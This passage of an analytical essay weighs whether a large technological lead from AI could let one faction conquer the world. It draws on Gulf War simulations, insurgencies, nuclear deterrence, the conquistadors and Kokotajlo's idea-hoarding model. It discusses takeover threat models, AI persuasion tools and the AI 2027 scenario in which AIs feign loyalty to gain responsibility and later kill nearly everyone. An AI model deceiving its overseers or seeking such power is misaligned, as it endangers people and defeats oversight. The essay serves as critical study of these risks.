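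Biddle looked at two Iraqi mistakes. The Guard had parked its tanks behind loose piles of sand, which revealed their positions to the Americans and did not stop shells. Its forward observers failed to warn the main force, so many crews were in air-raid shelters when the attack began. He then varied two American advantages: thermal sights, which worked through the storm, and control of the air, which had made Iraqi crews afraid to stay in their vehicles. In one run he also had the Americans arrive in small groups instead of a tight formation.

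| Case | American advantages | Iraqi mistakes | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Sights and air control | Poor positions, no warning | 2 |
| A | Sights and air control | Neither | Almost 50 |
| B | Sights and air control | No warning | 5 |
| C | Sights and air control | Poor positions | About 2 |
| D | Air control only | Poor positions | 39 |
| E | Air control only | Poor positions, no warning | 16 |
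| F | Neither | Poor positions, no warning | 40 |
| G | Sights and air control, but a strung-out attack | Poor positions, no warning | More than 25 |

In case A the Americans keep all their technology but still lose more than 70% of their vehicles. The Iraqi tanks sit below ground level, where thermal sights can't find them, and come up to fire only when the Americans are close enough to be seen with ordinary optics. Correcting only one of their two mistakes hardly helps the Iraqis, because the other still gives the Americans a decisive opening.

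The table also shows that a technology's value depends on the enemy. Without thermal sights, the Americans lose 14 more vehicles if the Iraqis make both mistakes (base case to E), and 37 more if the Iraqis are alert but badly dug in (C to D). Biddle reports no run without the sights against a defence that makes neither mistake. But the Americans had only 68 armoured vehicles, so losing the sights could have added at most about 20 to their losses in case A.

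Other runs of the same model make technology look more important. Christenson and Zirkle (1992), in *73 Easting Battle Replication*, built the simulation that Biddle started from. When they gave the Iraqis thermal sights too but left them in their original, poor positions, the Americans lost nearly two vehicles for every Iraqi one. When they also turned the Iraqi vehicles to face the attack, the Americans lost about 65 of 67. In clear weather, when ordinary sights had almost the same range as thermal ones, losses were roughly even, though that run left out the air support that good weather would have allowed. They concluded that better sensors were a major cause of the one-sided result in the real battle.

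The two sets of results are compatible, because Janus simulates every crew as performing as well as an American one unless the analyst adds a specific mistake. The simulated Iraqis in Christenson and Zirkle's study therefore had American sights and mostly American skill. Real Iraqi crews with the same sights would probably have done much worse. Biddle acknowledges that his base case also makes the Iraqis far more competent than they were, and that they would have needed sweeping reforms to reach the standard in case A.

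The simulations are good evidence that skill can change how effective a weapon is, but their exact numbers don't deserve much trust. Christenson and Zirkle averaged only three runs, and their simulated tanks fired 477 rounds, while the real ones fired 125. They had to imitate the sandstorm by cutting off ordinary sights at 400 metres, and the model gave stationary vehicles more cover than they really had. Case A also depends on how deeply the Iraqi tanks are dug in. When the US Army ran a similar test with the turrets left exposed, its results looked much more like Biddle's cases with one mistake corrected.

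#### The critics and Biddle's reply

Four analysts challenged the article, and Biddle (1997) answered them point by point in *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"*. Daryl Press had argued that either superior skill or superior technology would have been enough on its own. For skill, he cited the battle of Burqan, where Marines with older equipment beat an Iraqi attack without loss. Biddle replied that the Marines were mostly defending there, which is easier than assaulting prepared positions. For technology, Press cited the battle of Wadi Al Batin, where he called the American M1 tank's armour nearly invulnerable. Biddle answered that the Iraqis destroyed four M1s in that battle, although at least 76 of their T-72s scored no more than 11 hits.

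Thomas Mahnken and Barry Watts objected that Biddle's case rested on a simulation of one short battle and neglected air power, and Thomas Keaney thought the battle was unrepresentative. Biddle pointed out that the simulations took up about eight of the article's 40 pages and that other fights against the Republican Guard had gone the same way. He added that bombing could not explain Iraq's incompetence, because its army had performed little better against Iran in the 1980s, when it faced almost no threat from the air. These are strong answers to the charge that he relied on one battle, but they don't make the simulated losses more precise.

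In the same reply Biddle says he suspects the result would have been quite similar if Iraq had owned American equipment and used it as badly as it used its own. If so, the Gulf War is weaker evidence about leads than Aschenbrenner thinks, because the coalition might have won with losses just as low without a lead. But Biddle doesn't dismiss large leads, since he also says that gross technological inferiority would surely have been disabling.

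Biddle later expanded the argument into a book, *Military Power*. He maintains that force employment, the doctrine and tactics with which an army uses its weapons, has become more important since 1900 as weapons have become deadlier. This is a problem for Kokotajlo if the leading side faces a skilled enemy, which can hide, disperse and avoid mistakes that would expose it to the new weapons. It is less of a problem if AI also improves the leading side's planning and tactics, as Kokotajlo expects it to through better command and control. The outcome would still depend partly on the enemy's competence.

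### When the better-armed side loses

The United States had far better weapons than its enemies in Vietnam and Afghanistan and lost both wars. The Soviet Union also failed in Afghanistan between 1979 and 1989. A reader of the 2020 post suggested that the stronger side in such wars had been more than twenty years ahead, and asked how large such leads had been historically.

Kokotajlo doubted that measuring a technological lead in years was useful here. He replied that a technologically advanced superpower had heavily supported the insurgents, who were behind in most areas but fully up to date in some of the most important ones. He also called these insurgencies a different kind of war, fought almost entirely over people's loyalty.

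The point about superpowers holds for Vietnam, where the North had Soviet anti-aircraft missiles and jets, and for the Afghan guerrillas who received American Stinger missiles in the 1980s. It doesn't hold for the Taliban after 2001, who retook Kabul in 2021 although no superpower was arming them on that scale. The commenter who questioned the teleported Germany had already raised this case in 2019, calling the technology gap very close to thirty years. Kokotajlo agreed about Afghanistan but wasn't sure what it implied for AI.

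His point about loyalty is stronger, but it also limits his argument, because anyone trying to rule the world would have to win that kind of war too. John Wentworth, the AI alignment researcher who had commented that destroying the enemy was no longer the hard part, explained why. An enemy is a group of people with different goals, he wrote, so a winner needs some way to make each of them comply. He saw three possibilities:

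- **Destroy the enemy's capacity to fight.** Better weapons help directly. Whatever caused the conflict is probably still there, though, so the winner may have to do it again.
- **Bargain with the enemy's leaders.** The leaders accept terms and make their own people obey. Japan surrendered this way in 1945. Weapons provide the threat, but the winner has to leave the leadership intact and able to give orders.
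- **Build a new state.** The winner replaces the old government, and then has to overcome resistance group by group while it creates police, courts and an administration.

Wentworth thought Western countries had repeatedly ended up with the last of these, because they didn't want to kill everyone and had no central authority they were willing to leave in charge. More firepower does little for a government that needs people to pay taxes, report crimes and join the police. He saw little use for armed robots or computer-aimed guns in that kind of governing, apart from intimidation.

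Occupation also takes a lot of people. A rule of thumb mentioned in the comments calls for about one soldier per fifty inhabitants. By that rule, Afghanistan, with around 30 million people in 2011, would have needed 600,000 soldiers, but foreign forces there peaked at about 140,000. Another reader pointed out that Britain ruled India with roughly one Briton for every 2,000 subjects. Most of Britain's soldiers and administrators there were Indian, so cooperation from the population can evidently make up for a very small occupying force.

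Kokotajlo found the scheme insightful but replied that a bargain with the enemy's leaders was still possible and that outright destruction shouldn't be ruled out in "crazy future AI scenarios". If he had been writing a list about unconventional war, he would have put more weight on persuasion, intelligence, and command and control.

Wentworth's and Kokotajlo's views were closer than they sound. Wentworth expected personalised propaganda and near-total surveillance to be a huge help in building a state, and Kokotajlo had already put both in the category he considered most important. Robots might also make up for some of the troops that occupiers have lacked. No past war has tested this properly. The United States flew armed drones over Afghanistan for almost all of its twenty-year war, but it never came close to tracking all movement there.

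## Whether AI could create such a lead, and whether it would be enough

The 2020 post begins with one side already far ahead. In his 2019 post on soft takeoff, Kokotajlo had tried to explain how that might happen. He put the chance of a single AI project gaining a decisive strategic advantage at 30% or more.

### Hoarding ideas

His opponents thought a project could get that far ahead only by out-innovating the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo answered with a simple model in which each project makes discoveries and either publishes or hoards them. Every project can use all the public ideas plus its own hoard, so the project with the largest hoard has the most ideas to use, even if its rivals together discover far more. If having more ideas also speeds up research, that project's advantage grows.

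For this to work, the hoard has to stay secret and the project has to stay solvent. Kokotajlo argued that research might speed up ten- or a hundredfold but spying would not, because spies would still be working inside human institutions. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build its first bomb. The AI company DeepMind was then losing about a billion dollars a year, which its parent company covered, and he thought a leading project could survive on that kind of support for about five years.

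Paul Christiano, whose description of a soft takeoff Kokotajlo had borrowed, objected that a project that refuses to sell its inventions would fall behind, because its competitors would earn money from theirs and could spend it on more research. Kokotajlo conceded that this problem could be severe if AI were making the economy grow very fast, since backers rich enough to fund the leading project one year might be poor by comparison the next.

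Christiano accepted that a major world power could pull ahead and eventually "win a war handily". He doubted that a company could, because a company with more computing power than everybody else would already account for a large share of the world's spending. Kokotajlo suggested that a government could tax the whole booming economy and give the money to a project that published nothing. Another reader thought companies could sell the use of an AI without revealing how it worked, as Google does with its search engine.

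Kokotajlo's more recent estimates strengthen Christiano's argument. In 2019 he thought AI progress came mainly from rare, smart people talking face to face. In August 2026 he told Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, that ten times as much computing power might make AI research about three times faster. If so, a project that can't pay for chips will struggle to keep its lead through secrecy alone.

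### The step he withdrew

Kokotajlo withdrew part of the argument in January 2021, in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* ("DSA" means decisive strategic advantage). He had confused two measures of a lead, the number of hoarded ideas and the time rivals would need to catch up.

Suppose the world discovers ten useful ideas a year and a thirty-year lead is decisive. The decisive gap is then 300 ideas, and a project three years ahead is 30 ideas ahead. If AI makes everyone ten times faster, rivals find 100 ideas a year and 300 ideas take only three years, which is why Kokotajlo had thought a three-year lead would be enough. But the leader is still only 30 ideas ahead, and its rivals can now find those in 0.3 years. To be three years ahead at the new pace, it has to increase its lead tenfold, to 300 ideas.

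He compared the projects to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, with one starting three seconds ahead. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. The lead in time likewise stays constant if every project keeps all its ideas secret. If 90% of the leader's new ideas are public, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars, and the gap in seconds shrinks greatly.

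How long the leader needs depends on its share of the world's discoveries. Suppose it starts with 30 ideas and hoards everything it finds, while its rivals publish everything. It needs 270 more ideas:

years needed = 270 ÷ (leader's share × ideas discovered worldwide per year)

| Speed-up | Ideas per year | Leader finds 10% | Leader finds 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 100 | 27 years | 9 years |
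| 100 times | 1,000 | 2.7 years | 0.9 years |

For a twenty-year gap, or 200 ideas, these times would be a little over a third shorter. Kokotajlo thought that a corporation doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage. In this example, his view is plausible if progress is a hundred times faster, but hard to believe if it is only ten times faster.

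Kokotajlo still maintained that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be decisive during a soft takeoff, and that leads of that length are reasonably common today. But he gave up the argument that the leader had a reasonable chance of keeping such a lead. He told a commenter that the corrected argument led to "something close to the opposite conclusion", because leads shrink automatically when many projects contribute to progress. He also admitted he was confused, since his model now seemed to contradict his view that rapid takeovers have happened many times in history.

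The 2020 post assumes a gap of twenty human-years, so the retraction doesn't refute it, but the retraction does make such a gap harder to explain in a world where many factions have AI. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that American companies were about six months ahead of China's. A six-month lead equals twenty human-years only if the rivals are innovating forty times faster than people do now, and the lead would still have to be six months after that speed-up.

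### From better AI to better weapons

A lead in AI also has to become a lead in weapons. In the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that by 2030 AI speeds up progress in undersea sensing tenfold. By 2040 the field would have made a century of progress at the old rate. The US Navy plans to build twelve Columbia-class submarines to carry nuclear missiles. Before the last one first went to sea, undersea sensing would be fifty years beyond the level expected by the end of that submarine's service.

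This is an illustration, and Pruet and colleagues write that there is no sound way yet to project AI's effect on science. They quote the head of Microsoft, who wants to fit 250 years of progress in chemistry and materials into 25 years. They also quote the computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan, who warn that AI could slow science by getting better predictions out of wrong theories, so that researchers keep those theories longer. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research group Forethought argued in 2025 that AI could bring a century of technological progress within a decade.

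The evidence that AI can do research has become stronger since then. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in November 2026 that public models could complete some tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, succeeding half the time, compared with about one hour in March 2025. But METR's tasks mostly involve software, and models still have weaknesses as researchers. Epoch AI, another research group, found in November 2026 that they tended to reuse existing ideas and rely on first attempts.

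Weapons need testing, factories and trained users as well as a design. Suppose design takes ten of the twenty years and AI cuts that to six months, while testing and production take the other ten and AI cuts that to five. The whole programme would still take five and a half years. Kokotajlo's estimate of less than one year requires nearly every stage to become about twenty times faster.

Such a lead looks impossible for some weapons but possible for others. Construction of the first Columbia-class submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, according to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025). Ukraine's interceptor drones took only months. Much of Kokotajlo's list consists of small, cheap machines, so he chose technologies that suit his argument.

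Armies can also be slow to adopt technology that is already available. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's military impact depends mostly on how militaries assimilate it. He compared an unprepared military to someone at a feast with their jaw wired shut. A small group building a robot force from scratch would have fewer old habits to overcome, but it would also have no bases, supply lines or experience of war.

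### Nuclear deterrence

Even a large conventional lead may be useless against a country that can answer an invasion with nuclear weapons. In *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence could remove this obstacle. He imagines sensors that find submarines and mobile missile launchers, tiny drones that sabotage nuclear forces, and far better missile defence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have raised similar concerns.

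Nuclear deterrence depends on a country's ability to launch a second strike, meaning to retaliate after it is attacked. In a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, discussed how an attacker might prevent one. It could destroy all the enemy's weapons at once, disable the networks that carry the order to fire, or shoot down the missiles in flight. They doubt that AI will make any of these methods reliable.

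Destroying all of a defender's nuclear weapons is hard because the attacker has almost no room for error. If it had a 99% chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, and each attempt was independent, its chance of destroying all of them would be only 37%. A single surviving submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. The defender doesn't need AI as good as the attacker's to make its weapons hard to find or hit. Seawater blocks radar, and sonar has to pick out very quiet submarines in a noisy ocean. On land, the defender can hide launchers under netting, build decoys or drive the launchers faster.

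Cutting communications may not prevent retaliation either. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may order a nuclear response if Britain has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system meant to retaliate automatically if its leaders were dead. Missile defence has to cope with cheap decoys and attacks from unexpected directions. Winter-Levy says the United States is discussing a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over twenty years and stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

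The political scientist James Fearon reaches a similar conclusion in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a RAND collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). He stresses that nobody can test a disarming strike beforehand. In his view, even a state with massive economic and conventional military advantages from AI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed peer. This view directly challenges Kokotajlo's last premise.

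The case on the other side is mainly about cost. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that disarming a rival has been too expensive rather than physically impossible. He thinks AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper for the leading country by the mid-2030s. That country could then afford satellites and underwater drones to track submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in space.

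His numbers don't quite support this. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, and defence becomes the better bargain once interceptors cost $100,000. That would take a hundredfold reduction, but he predicts a tenfold one, which would only make the costs equal. In the accounts of the two rocket companies he relies on, research and administration make up about 50% to 70% of spending. If AI did all of that work for free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest of the saving would have to come from cheaper parts and manufacturing. Pimpale does expect parts to become cheaper, since some satellite instruments sell for over $100,000 but contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of components.

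Speed could matter more than cost. Winter-Levy cites a study in which Tom Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least the next twenty years. Stefanick assumes that both sides keep improving, but in Kokotajlo's scenario only one side does, at least at first, so the study doesn't show that submarines would stay hidden from a side with a twenty-year lead. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that a very fast takeoff could create dangerous periods before the defender adapts. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* goes further, arguing that nuclear weapons would protect a country without a comparable AI industry only temporarily.

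Leaders would also have to be willing to gamble. The United States didn't attack the Soviet Union when it alone had nuclear weapons, partly because its leaders thought the public wouldn't tolerate an attack. A small group trying to rule the world might have fewer scruples, but it would still have to risk its survival on an untested plan. A twenty-year lead in the weapons on Kokotajlo's list probably wouldn't be enough, because none of them reliably removes that risk.

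### Cortés and his allies

Kokotajlo bases his view that a small group could conquer the world on events in the early sixteenth century. His *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020) describes three men who seized enormous territories or trade routes with tiny forces. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and conquered the Aztec empire within about two years. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers and took its emperor hostage. Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand European troops when he captured strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal.

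The Spanish and Portuguese had better technology than their enemies, but not overwhelmingly better. Some of Afonso's opponents had more cannons than he did, and many of Cortés's men swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good. Kokotajlo thinks strategic and diplomatic cunning made up the difference. The invaders had experience of conquering unfamiliar places, while their opponents had never faced anything like them.

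Critics replied that disease accounted for much of the conquerors' success. Kokotajlo first added that such conquests might require "times of chaos & disruption", then withdrew the caveat after reading three history books. Afonso succeeded without help from plague, but he wanted only ports, so his case is weaker evidence about ruling whole empires.

Local allies are a bigger problem for the comparison. By Kokotajlo's figures, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 allied warriors at the final assault on the Aztec capital. A reader commenting on a talk Kokotajlo gave that June pointed out that the region's peoples were often hostile to each other and wanted allies against the strongest local power. After the conquest, the Spanish ruled through local elites and kept existing systems of tribute. On this account, Cortés won largely by taking over a local rebellion.

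In his talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo described military takeover as "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you", with each victory bringing more allies for the next battle. Weapons are only part of that explanation. He doubted that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and training would have conquered Mexico, so by his own reasoning a faction whose only advantage is better weapons shouldn't expect to conquer the world.

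The list of weapons came from the same conversation. John Wentworth asked which technologies would be most useful to someone trying to take over the world. Kokotajlo replied that he had a list of modern equivalents of the conquistadors' armour and might write a blog post about them. He published the post a month later.

### Taking over from within

An AI that recruits people would resemble Cortés more than one that designs rifles would. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Persuasion Tools* (2020), Kokotajlo describes how AI might help with recruiting. Chatbots could learn from millions of conversations which arguments work on which people. "Coaches" could study a person's history and tell a user what to say to that person. He thought even a coach that made requests 30% more likely to succeed would be a big deal, and that such tools could leave the world with fewer, more powerful ideologies.

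He did not expect these tools to drive the world insane, though. He thought the tools would improve gradually, defences would improve too, and people's ability to reason together would get worse, but not massively. This forecast is modest, given that he considered persuasion, politics and ideology by far the most likely route to AI takeover.

In his reply to Christiano in the 2021 review, Kokotajlo said he imagined a corporation taking over the US government through "tech-enhanced lobbying, activism, and maybe some skullduggery" rather than war, usually after AIs had taken over the corporation. Unlike a conqueror, the corporation would not need to out-innovate a major power, and it would gain that power's army and nuclear weapons without fighting them. It would still have to deal with every other nuclear-armed country.

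Some evidence supports the first step. Kevin Frazier, who interviewed Kokotajlo for Lawfare, mentioned research by Jillian Fisher at the University of Washington showing that subtly biased chatbots can change their users' views. Controlling a government would take much more, because officials, courts and rival parties can push back.

### Robot armies

Weapons feature more in Kokotajlo's later scenarios, but they tend to arrive after the political struggle is mostly over. In the darker ending of *AI 2027*, which he published with colleagues in 2025, the AIs pretend to be loyal while people give them more and more responsibility. Competition with China is a reason to build robots and weapons on a huge scale. The AIs wait until they no longer need human help, then kill nearly everyone with biological weapons, which the 2020 list leaves out.

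Robots would also help with the production problem. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that if machines could do almost all human work and build more machines, the economy might double every year or faster. At its current growth rate of 3% or 4% a year, it takes about twenty years to double, so annual doubling would fit twenty years of ordinary growth into one. A country with such an economy could mass-produce new weapons far sooner than its rivals. In the same interview, he spoke of American companies building "giant robot armies" that would make other countries' militaries obsolete.

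But an industrial boom on that scale would be hard to hide. Winter-Levy argues that rivals would notice new factories, sensor networks and missile defences, and would have more time to respond than if the breakthrough were only in software. Kokotajlo expects rivals to be frightened and try to stop the leader, possibly starting a third world war.

Kokotajlo now wants to prevent anyone from getting that far ahead. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* plan would delay superintelligence until 2040. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that participating countries would do new AI research and training in data centres open to foreign inspectors. They would also publish the results, he said, so that companies in several countries could catch up. In terms of his 2019 model, this would prevent any project from building up a hoard.
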